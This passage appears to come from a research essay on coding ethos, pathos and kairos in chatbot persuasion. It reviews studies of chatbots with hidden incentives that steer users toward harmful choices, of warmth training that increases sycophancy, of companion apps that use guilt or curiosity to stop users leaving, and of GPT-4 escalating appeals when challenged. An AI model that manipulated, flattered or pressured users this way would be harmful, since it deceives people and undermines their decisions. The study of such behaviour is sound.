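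Careless lawyers are weak evidence for either side, since they may not have noticed the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested directly how a track record affects trust. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. Some participants had a model that was always right, and others had one that was always wrong.

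When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. The questions were so hard that participants had little chance of spotting bad advice by themselves. In an earlier test, students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options.

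Reliance started high and fell only when participants saw that the model had been wrong. This fits Sætra's emphasis on reputation, because participants trusted the model before it had earned their trust. It also fits Hinton's view that a convincing conversation can sustain trust, at least while users can't see the model's record.

### Whose character is at stake

When a chatbot tells a user who is deciding whether to get vaccinated, "I gain nothing whatever you decide," the statement may be true of the model. But if the clinic that runs the chatbot earns a fee for each vaccination, the statement would reassure the user about the model's interests when the clinic's are the ones that matter.

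Rhetoricians use the term "first persona" for the speaker that a text presents, as distinct from its real author. Hinton adds a "zero persona," which covers the people and companies that create and control the machine and the values they choose when they train it. He treats this as part of the first persona because the makers' decisions shape how the machine speaks, even if the user never thinks about them.

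Hinton's term covers both developers and operators, but their interests can conflict. A developer may train a model to be honest, and an operator such as a clinic may then instruct it to fill appointments. When measuring manipulation, it is better to ask about the model, the developer and the operator separately.

A transcript won't usually reveal such a conflict. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants sought everyday advice from models, some of which steered them to serve a hidden incentive. Beliefs shifted by an average of 15.7 points with GPT-4o and 15.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those figures count movement in either direction and include conversations without manipulation, so they don't show how far the hidden incentives moved people. The standardised effects were small, at about 0.15. The experiment's design is more useful than these figures, because the researchers knew which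 models had a hidden incentive and could compare them with the rest.

Some scholars would object that a language model has no character to assess. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model produces text without intending to communicate or modeling the reader's state of mind. Carolyn Miller had earlier described a person addressing a machine as stranded in a "rhetorical desert", though she attributed this partly to people's unwillingness to credit the machine with agency. If rhetoric requires a speaker who means something, a chatbot's apparent goodwill is only a pattern in its text that readers mistake for a person's goodwill.

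Hinton answers that Bender and colleagues assert their definition of communication without arguing for it. The definition also has the odd consequence that someone who doesn't realise the other party is a machine would be wrong to believe they were communicating, even though the experience would be exactly the same as communicating with a person.

This is a good reply for ethos, because ethos depends on what the audience perceives. It doesn't settle whether a model can manipulate anyone, since several definitions of manipulation require an intention. An operator who told the model to hide a sales target would supply that intention, whether or not the model had one. The claim that models have no picture of their reader is also much harder to defend for 2026 systems than for 2021 systems.

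### Experience the model never had

Suppose the chatbot had written, "I had flu badly two winters ago, and I was off work for a fortnight." This would be ordinary ethos if a nurse wrote it, and also a little evidence about how bad flu can be. The statement is false when a model writes it, and a user who believes it acquires a faulty belief, so the statement counts as manipulation on any account that includes trickery. A coder who sees only the sentence can't tell the two cases apart.

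The claim "In my experience, the soreness passes in a day" is harder to judge, because the model may be summarising thousands of patients' reports, which would be better evidence than one nurse's memory. Hinton distinguishes between having dealt with many cases and having been there and felt it. A machine could truthfully claim the first kind of experience by mentioning how many cases it has analysed. Listeners also care whether the experience is relevant. Passengers in a damaged plane, for example, would rather have a wartime pilot than one with more hours of peaceful flying. Coders could mark claims of first-person experience separately, then judge whether each could be true of a model.

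Models may not use such claims much unless someone asks for them. Stanford University (2025) describes research in which participants read persuasive messages without knowing who had written them. Participants attributed the persuasiveness of the human messages to narrative and personal experience, and of the model's messages to logical reasoning and clear facts. These were readers' impressions, not a count of claims. An operator could also easily ask a model for a moving personal story.

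### Flattery and goodwill

Flattery is false goodwill, in Aristotle's sense, when it replaces advice the user needs. "You've thought about this more carefully than most people" does harm if the model says it to avoid correcting the user, but not if a frank correction follows.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with a persuader's success. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so persuaders may have praised people who were already starting to agree. People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking resisted persuasion best.

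Pleasantness is much more common than outright flattery. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with users more often than human persuaders did and exchanged more pleasantries. It also wrote four times as many sentences and used more long words, which may have made it sound authoritative. It gave practical help too, such as naming vegan brands, and the researchers consider this one of the main reasons for its success. Such help is closer to real goodwill than a compliment is, although it can also serve a hidden sales target.

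A model may be polite because it was instructed to be. Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive* that politeness and civility were among the strategies the election chatbots used most, but Lin and colleagues had told them to be respectful. A polite model also doesn't always give way. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that when 72 management consultants challenged GPT-4's answers, the model defended them more intensely the harder the consultants pushed. A good adviser does the same when right, so this counts against the model's goodwill only where its answers were wrong.

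Coders can find praise in a transcript, but they need to read the user's messages to judge whether it was deserved. A better test of goodwill would present the model with a user's bad plan and record whether its replies point out the flaws. Researchers could vary how attached the user seems to the plan, since a model with false goodwill should correct more attached users less often.

### Sounding careful

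A model can also gain trust by sounding careful about what it knows. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes wording that ties a claim to evidence from wording that only sounds modest. "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond" is a genuine marker of uncertainty, because it identifies the evidence. Saying that a question is "deeply nuanced" is performed hesitancy, because it doesn't explain what is uncertain or why. "It depends on how one defines causation" is also performed hesitancy if the writer never gives a definition. In the flu conversation, calling vaccination "a complex and personal decision" would be performed hesitancy, but mentioning that only 60 people in the trial caught flu would not.

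Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, from publications such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, with 75 by non-experts and 75 by language models. The human essays dated from before November 2022, to exclude AI assistance. Four models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote on questions taken from the experts' essays. The models were instructed to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty.

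| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per 100 sentences | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Sets of three parallel phrases per essay | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Essays that end by leaving the question open | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The models used twice as much performed hesitancy as either human group. Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models on the main scores. The models also wrote nearly twice as many sets of three parallel phrases as the experts. Their essays had about 13% more sentences, which explains only a small part of that gap.

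Bakhshi combines the counts, each divided by the number of sentences, into a score for the mismatch between rhetoric and evidence:

mismatch = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) / (genuine markers + 1)

The average score was 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.017 for models. Genuine markers hardly affect the score, because the formula divides by 1 plus their figure. That figure was 0.283 for experts and 0.242 for models, so the denominator differs by only 3%. The score therefore mostly reflects ornament and performed hesitancy, and the separate counts are more informative.

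A language model did the labelling, and Bakhshi did not formally check its reliability against human coders. Bakhshi thinks the prompt's request to engage honestly with uncertainty reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have led the models to add modest-sounding phrases that nobody had asked the human authors for. The study also did not compare anyone's confidence with what they knew, and how confident an essay sounds does not show whether it is accurate. To measure miscalibration, researchers would need to check whether the claims that models hedge are false more often than the claims they state flatly.

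### When people think they are talking to an AI

The same message can have a different effect depending on who people think wrote it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person. In both cases a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's view.

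Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino reports that they explicitly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. He attributes this to their belief that an AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, people described an AI's opinions as hard-coded or not really opinions at all, so they saw little point in trying to change them. Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for their own view, which strengthens it.

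Three changes to the experiment support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, and also when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message that they couldn't answer.

The effect depends on what people believe about the speaker, but it isn't quite ethos, because participants could stop arguing with the AI without finding it wise or kind. Labeling the model's sentences would miss the effect, because the difference appears in the user's replies.

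FBK Magazine describes a debate study in which participants who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to agree with it. The researchers could not tell whether the belief caused the agreement or whether agreeing led participants to think their opponent was an AI. Tomaino and his colleague ruled out the second explanation in their own experiments by assigning the belief themselves.

Other experiments have found no advantage. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels. Participants couldn't reply to the message, so this fits Tomaino's result for one-way messages. Gallegos and colleagues suggest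 that a label might matter more for messages that used personal stories, because their own messages relied on evidence, which readers can find credible whoever wrote it.

The results for conspiracy theories are harder to reconcile with Tomaino's. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers an experiment in which conversations with a model reduced belief about equally whether or not people recognised it as an AI. Perhaps arguing back protected people less because it is harder to answer detailed evidence about a historical event than to think of new reasons for a personal preference.

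An AI may also benefit from the reputation of AI in general. In four studies with 2,061 people, *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* found that people considered AI sources less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than human sources. They were also more receptive to opposing views from an AI. These studies used potentially polarising issues, where readers have more reason to suspect a human author of taking sides. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose less polarised issues.

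Jones and colleagues found that participants trusted models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also helped the models more than it helped the human advisers. But the human advisers wrote their own arguments, so the gap could come from differences in the arguments as well as from whether the adviser was a person or a model.

### Disclosing the AI and disclosing its purpose

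Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to ensure users know they are interacting with an AI. The week before that date, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot promoting a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw no notice, and some saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. Others saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal.

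Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably made no difference because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more, which fits Tomaino's account of why people resist. They also rated the chatbot less warmly, considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. This is the clearest evidence that Hinton's zero persona matters to users, who held the campaign responsible once they knew what it had told the chatbot to do.

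The warning in *Just the Facts* had no such effect, perhaps because it revealed only the intent to persuade, while the British notice also revealed an order to conceal that intent. A chatbot that admits it is arguing for a policy may keep its credibility, but one ordered to hide that fact can no longer claim to be honest. An experiment could test this by telling one group about the goal and another about both the goal and the order to conceal it.

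AI labels may affect what people think of a text without changing how much it persuades them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited wider effects. The Debrief reports that an AI label made accurate information less credible but often made misinformation more credible. If that result holds up, a label could lead readers to trust the wrong texts.

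### Which kinds of ethos coders can find

Coders can reliably look for some kinds of ethos in a transcript, but for nearly all of these kinds, they need outside facts to decide whether the trust is deserved.

| Kind of ethos | Is the transcript enough to find it? | What is needed to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the speaker | Yes | Facts about the model, developer and operator |
| Manner | Partly: hedges and compliments are visible | Accuracy of the claims, and users' ratings of trust |
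| Praise or criticism of others | Usually, with enough context | Facts about the person |
| Borrowed authority | Yes | Whether the source exists, is competent and said it |
| Reputation | Only if someone mentions it | The model's record, and users' trust beforehand |

A single ethos label would combine all five rows, so researchers should label them separately and record which model wrote the text, what the operator told it to do and what users knew about it. To measure reputation, they could ask users how much they trust the chatbot before it writes anything. They could then ask again afterwards to see whether that trust changed. A control group that talked to the same chatbot about something unrelated would help to show how much of any change came from the message.

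## Pathos: telling emotional appeals from emotional manipulation

What a user feels is as hard to read from a transcript as how much the user trusts the chatbot. A message can be full of emotional language and stir no feeling at all, while a flat statement of fact can frighten someone badly. People call a message emotional for at least four reasons:

| Where the emotion is | Example from the flu conversation | What a coder needs |
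|---|---|---|
| Expressed by the speaker | "I'm really worried about you." | The wording |
| Described in someone else | "Your father was terrified when the ambulance came." | The wording |
| Named in the listener | "You told me how frightened you were last winter." | The wording, and the user's earlier messages |
| Induced in the listener | "Your father is 81, and his old ward is full again." | Evidence of what the user felt |

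Only emotion induced in the audience is pathos in Aristotle's sense. The example of induced emotion contains no emotion word, and it might alarm one reader and bore another. Expressing, describing or naming a feeling may help to induce one, but a coder who marks the wording records at most an attempt to induce emotion.

Researchers who study emotion in text make similar distinctions. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) separates what an author feels, what the author expresses, what readers think the author feels, and what readers feel themselves. Most labelled datasets are meant to capture expressed emotion. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) adds the emotions of the people a text describes, and finds that software does much better when it predicts each person's emotion separately than when it gives the whole text one label.

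Even datasets about readers' emotions often rely on coders' guesses. For Buechel and Hahn's *EmoBank* (2017), some coders rated the emotion a sentence expressed and others rated the emotion it evoked. The second group had to estimate what an average reader would feel rather than report their own feelings. The PolarIs coders faced a similar problem when they labelled pathos.

The gap between intended and felt emotion can be large. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) asked eight language models to add a chosen emotion, such as fear or enjoyment, to short arguments. The models made the arguments more emotional 94% of the time, but human judges disagreed with the intended emotion in 74% of cases. In a later experiment, people asked which emotion they felt most strongly reported feeling one for only 51.6% of the arguments, although models had rewritten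 four fifths of them to be emotional.

It is better to ask users directly. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), which concerns literature, treats a reader's successive ratings as one trajectory instead of unrelated labels. A chatbot study could similarly ask users every few turns how they feel, though the question might make them more wary of an emotional appeal.

### What an angry person believes

In Book II of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that a speaker who wants to make people angry must know what state of mind angry people are in, whom they get angry with, and on what grounds. He defines anger as a painful impulse to take revenge for an unjustified slight against oneself or one's friends. It is always directed at a particular person, such as Cleon, rather than at mankind in general. He adds that people who are ill, poor or in love get angry easily, especially at anyone who makes light of their distress.

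Suppose the chatbot tells the flu user, who is tired and has a cold, that the clinic's receptionist read both of his messages and chose to ignore them. He now has the state of mind, the target and the grounds for anger. But if the messages went into a spam folder, nobody slighted him, and his anger rests on a false belief. It would probably fade if he learned what happened, since Aristotle observes that people grow calm towards those who slighted them involuntarily or seem to have done so.

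A speaker can exploit the belief whether or not it is true. Aristotle ends his chapter on anger by advising the speaker to portray opponents as people who deserve it.

Now suppose the receptionist really did ignore the messages. The user's anger is fair, and it is a reason to complain or find another clinic, but it has no bearing on whether the vaccine works. A chatbot that used that anger to put him off vaccination would be warping the rule in the way Aristotle objected to.

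Coders can therefore test whether the emotion fits the facts, in kind and strength, and whether it bears on the decision. To do this, they can write down which emotion a message seems meant to cause, who or what that emotion is directed at, and what the user would have to believe to feel it. They can then check that belief like any other factual claim.

### One warning, three situations

Imagine that a chatbot sends this warning:

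> Your boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide. You can't smell it, and it could kill your children while they sleep. Please don't spend tonight in the flat until an engineer has checked it.

| Situation | Does the fear fit the facts? | Does it bear on the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The user has mentioned a yellow boiler flame and headaches that clear outdoors. | Yes | Yes |
| The boiler passed an inspection this morning and everyone is well. The chatbot's operator sells inspections. | No | It would if it were true |
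| The flame is yellow and the headaches are real, but the chatbot adds that the user should buy life insurance tonight. | Yes | It bears on leaving, but hardly on the insurance |

The warning is word for word the same each time, so it would get the same pathos label. A coder or LLM judge shown only the warning could not tell whether it was warranted or invented. Google DeepMind's definition of a fear appeal requires an exaggerated or invented danger, so applying it also takes facts from outside the warning.

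The right strength for an emotion is harder to judge than the truth of the claim behind it. If the user had mentioned only a headache, a leak would be unlikely, but a leak can kill, and a night at a friend's is a small inconvenience. Some fear would be reasonable, and two careful coders could disagree about how much.

A warning can also pass the test and still be manipulative on some accounts. Klenk would count the warning as manipulation, even in the flat with the yellow flame, if the operator would have sent it to every customer regardless of the evidence. The test also does not deal well with nagging and other kinds of pressure.

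### Whether emotion gets in the way of reasoning

Chen, Klenk and colleagues argue against treating pathos itself as a warning sign, because fear is justified when the house is burning. If emotional influence bypasses reason, however, coders should treat pathos as a warning sign. Many researchers who build datasets of bad arguments do roughly this by listing emotional appeal as a type of fallacy.

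The opposing view is that a fitting emotion is part of good reasoning, because it makes people attend to what matters. Someone who read the carbon monoxide warning, believed it, and went to bed would have reasoned worse than someone who got scared and left. Coders who accept this view should treat pathos as a neutral label and record the emotion's fit and relevance separately. They would clear the version of the boiler warning based on real symptoms, whereas coders who hold the bypassing view would flag every version.

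The boiler case supports the second view. But emotion could still impair reasoning in practice, and Chen and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that it does. They took 200 short fallacious arguments and used four models to produce 800 versions that were more emotional, by adding a story or an image or by swapping in loaded words. Three people judged each argument. They called 91% of the originals fallacious but only 86% of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the type of fallacy in the emotional versions, with an average F1 score 14.5% lower. For three of the four models, loaded words impaired people's judgement the most, even though they added the least text.

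The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. People can miss a fallacy without being persuaded by the argument, and readers rated most of these arguments "not convincing at all".

Detection may have fallen partly because the rewriting changed some of the fallacies. In an earlier check, the models preserved the original fallacy only 89% of the time. The researchers then chose the models and techniques that preserved it best, but some altered arguments probably remained.

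In one experiment, people who reported feeling fear or sadness were worse at identifying fallacies than people who reported enjoyment. Fear might cloud judgement, or people who miss a fallacy might believe the argument and be frightened by it. The researchers did not control what anyone felt, so they could not distinguish between these explanations. They also included no sound arguments, so they could not test whether a fitting emotion helps people recognise a good reason.

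### Emotional messages against factual ones

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, used GPT-4o to make arguments more or less emotional while keeping their content. Readers compared each version with a different argument for the same side and said which was more convincing and which stirred stronger emotions. The study covered 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. In over half of cases, changing the emotion did not change which argument readers found more convincing. When it did, stronger emotion helped more often than it hurt, particularly in arguments from political debates.

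Those readers only had to judge arguments. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had British adults talk to a model, then asked them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The second of their two experiments compared eight strategies, including one meant to stir emotion and one that supplied information about the issue. A control group talked to a model about a non-political topic.

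Information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 percentage points. Asking for gradually larger commitments raised signing by 20.6 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points. The emotional strategy ranked between information and gradual commitment, so it beat information by less than 4.4 points. The paper does not report whether that difference was significant.

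The researchers also asked participants how strongly they had experienced the effect each strategy was meant to produce, and the strategies mostly worked as intended. This comes closer to measuring pathos than counting emotional words does, but it doesn't show whether the emotion was warranted. Someone who signs a petition because child poverty upsets them may have a good reason to sign.

Models may not rely much on emotion unless someone asks them to. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) found that models not told to use a particular style of persuasion favoured rational arguments, with a slight tendency towards the language of anger and sadness.

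### Advisers with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which some chatbots tried to steer people towards harmful choices. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations, which were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as dealing with criticism at work. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be over budget, tie the buyer to a subscription, or not exist. The harmful responses to criticism at work were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

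Participants rated the options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first version was a neutral assistant that tried to help. The second had a hidden instruction to promote one of the harmful options. The third had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

| Decisions | Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
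|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial | Switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional | Switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral assistant in finance, but the effect size in the results matches the lower figure.

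The list of tactics made no clear difference to how many people switched, much like the instruction to use manipulative cues in Google DeepMind's policy experiments. The tactics were also mostly pleasant. In the emotional situations, the third version used tactics meant to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt in only 5.1%. A coder who looked only for fear and guilt would miss most of these tactics.

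Participants seldom objected. In the emotional situations, 86.4% of those whose chatbot had a hidden aim but no list of tactics called it helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral assistant. Only 8.1% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers had not asked about one directly.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden aim can lead people to make bad choices, but it is weak evidence about pathos. "Emotional" refers to the subject of the decision, and Sabour and colleagues did not measure what participants felt during the conversation. The chatbot might have succeeded through bad arguments, or because people trusted it.

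The size of the effect is uncertain too. The neutral assistant gave good advice and no group decided without a chatbot, so the gap between the groups combines the harm done by one chatbot with the help given by another. A participant who moved from one harmful option to another also counted as switching to a harmful option. Each person made three decisions, but the main tests seem to have treated all 699 decisions as independent, which would make the results look more precise than they are. Nobody spent any money or faced the consequences of their decisions. On the other hand, the study excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, who may be easier to manipulate.

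### Warmth and accuracy

A chatbot can make users feel good without any hidden aim, because its developer trained it to be friendly. Warmth belongs partly to ethos and partly to pathos, and Aristotle leaves the details of goodwill to his chapters on emotion.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how such training affects a model's answers. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, the most capable of which was GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked them questions with known answers.

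Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average for any of the four question sets. The gap in error rate between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, so the warm models were also more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

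A summary from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how it could help.

The researchers made a good case that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, these versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, and their shorter replies explained little of the gap. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be. The models tested are much less capable than those of late 2026, and developers may since have found ways to train for warmth without losing accuracy.

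Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' mistakes, not the users' feelings or beliefs, so their study does not show that warmth persuades people. But it illustrates why coders shouldn't judge a sympathetic sentence by itself. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" is a fitting reply to someone who is sad, but it becomes a problem if the model then agrees that coughing stops heart attacks. Researchers could check for this by asking a model the same question with and without a sentence about the user's sadness. Adding that sentence should change the tone of the answer without changing its facts.

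## Kairos: measuring timing in a conversation

The warm models made more mistakes when a user had just mentioned feeling sad, so their answers depended on the moment as well as the question. A coder who read each answer by itself would miss this. Kairos raises the same difficulty, because people use the word for two things that need different evidence. One is wording about time, such as "only today" or "before it's too late". The other is the choice of when to say something in a conversation.

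The flu message contains both. Any coder can find the Friday deadline in the text. The sentence about the father's illness isn't urgent, but the chatbot may have brought him up at a moment when it would be especially persuasive. If the user had just asked how serious flu can be, the reminder answers the question. If the user had just written that he was tired and would decide tomorrow, it looks more like an attempt to stop him from waiting. To tell these apart, a coder has to know what the user wrote last and whether the chatbot had earlier chances to mention the father.

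Either kind of kairos can occur without the other. A shop that tells every visitor, every day, that its sale ends tonight uses urgent wording without choosing a moment for it. A chatbot that recommends a brand of vitamins just after a user describes a frightening diagnosis seems to have chosen its moment, even if it never mentions time.

### Where coding schemes put urgency

Researchers classify urgent wording differently. Google DeepMind's list of manipulative cues has a separate entry for false urgency or scarcity. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), which studies the persuasion of AI agents, also treats urgency as a separate tactic, alongside logical appeals and endorsements by an authority. By contrast, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, count "You're leaving already?" as emotional manipulation, which puts a remark about time under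 pathos. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) compares texts by models and people on six techniques: name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving, doubt, and exaggeration or minimisation. It would count an urgent sentence only if the sentence also used one of these techniques.

The measured rate of pathos depends on whether urgency counts as an emotional appeal. Suppose a model writes 100 replies, of which 5 try to frighten the user and another 10 only tell the user to act today. Pathos appears in 15% of replies if urgency counts and in 5% if it doesn't. Researchers can avoid this problem by labeling urgent wording separately and noting whether the deadline is real.

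None of these schemes has a label for timing, understandably, since they label passages of text and a passage alone doesn't show when in the conversation it was said. De Freitas and colleagues come closest to capturing timing, because they collected only replies to users who had just said goodbye.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". At least one appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones.

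The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times for each app and coded only the chatbot's reply to the goodbye. They judged 59% of these replies manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and none for Flourish. Excluding Flourish, the total is 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37.4%. The working paper's abstract gives 43%, but the counts for each app in the revised text support the lower figure, and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announces a talk on the research, gives the share as "over one-third".

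Two authors coded the replies and agreed almost perfectly, with alphas of 0.91 or higher for every app. But they had also drawn up the categories after reading the replies, so other coders might agree less. One category is pressing the user to answer by asking questions, and it isn't obvious when a friendly question becomes pressure.

Next, the researchers tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one copied from the apps. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

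| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restrains the user ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
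| Says the chatbot will suffer | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Another 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have had two labels.

According to the paper's abstract, manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large mainly because people who got the neutral reply hardly wrote anything. The average participant who was told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed about a minute and a half. But even the weakest tactic had a clear effect, and the researchers assigned the replies at random, so there is good evidence that the replies caused people to stay.

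In the researchers' analysis, curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages that people sent after all five tactics. Guilt explained none of it, and people did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 conversations that the researchers read, all from participants who had kept writing, three quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening. The "one more thing" message, the most effective "emotional" reply, therefore worked largely by withholding information, which a single pathos label would hide. It also did no measurable damage to the app's reputation, although readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. According to the HBS AI Institute, curiosity kept fewer people in the conversation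 when they perceived manipulative intent.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes and found no difference in how well the "one more thing" message worked. Sending the message as people were leaving seems to have been enough for it to work, even though neither group knew the chatbot well. But guilt might work better on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

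Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and people who really want to leave might behave differently. The experiments also compared different replies only at the moment of goodbye, so they show that wording matters when a user is leaving, but not that the same wording would have mattered less at another time. "Before you go" makes no sense in mid-conversation, but another of the paper's examples, an offer to show the user a selfie, could come at any point. Sending that offer to some people at the goodbye and to others five minutes earlier would test whether timing matters.

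The audit has a similar gap. The researchers coded only replies to goodbyes, so the 37.4% can't be compared with a rate for other replies. A chatbot that tells a departing user it exists only for them might say so throughout the conversation.

### Replies to a challenge

The second case concerns users who doubt an answer. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Akshita Joshi, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues coined the term "persuasion bombing" for how GPT-4 responded to management consultants who questioned its work. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) reports that the study involved 244 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. The 72 in Walsh's account are probably those who tried to check the model's answers. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged 4,339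 prompts.

The model responded in three steps. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, it added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept the conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider range of appeals, which the researchers sorted into ethos, logos and pathos. Ethos included showing its calculations and playing down errors while apologising for them. Logos included comparisons and precise-looking figures. Pathos included agreeing with the consultants, echoing their language, and describing the work as something "we" were doing together.

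This finding depends on the order of the turns. Counting appeals over the whole conversation would show that the model used all three, but not that it added them as the objections continued.

Some of the increase is unsurprising, because many of the consultants' messages asked for clarification or justification, and anyone who answers such a request will supply more logos. An honest adviser who had made a mistake would also apologise and show the corrected working. The escalation counts against the model only where its answers were wrong. Walsh's article says the model pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, which assumes that wrong answers could be identified, but Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might defend a recommendation against a professor in the same way, and that the researchers tested a model from 2023.

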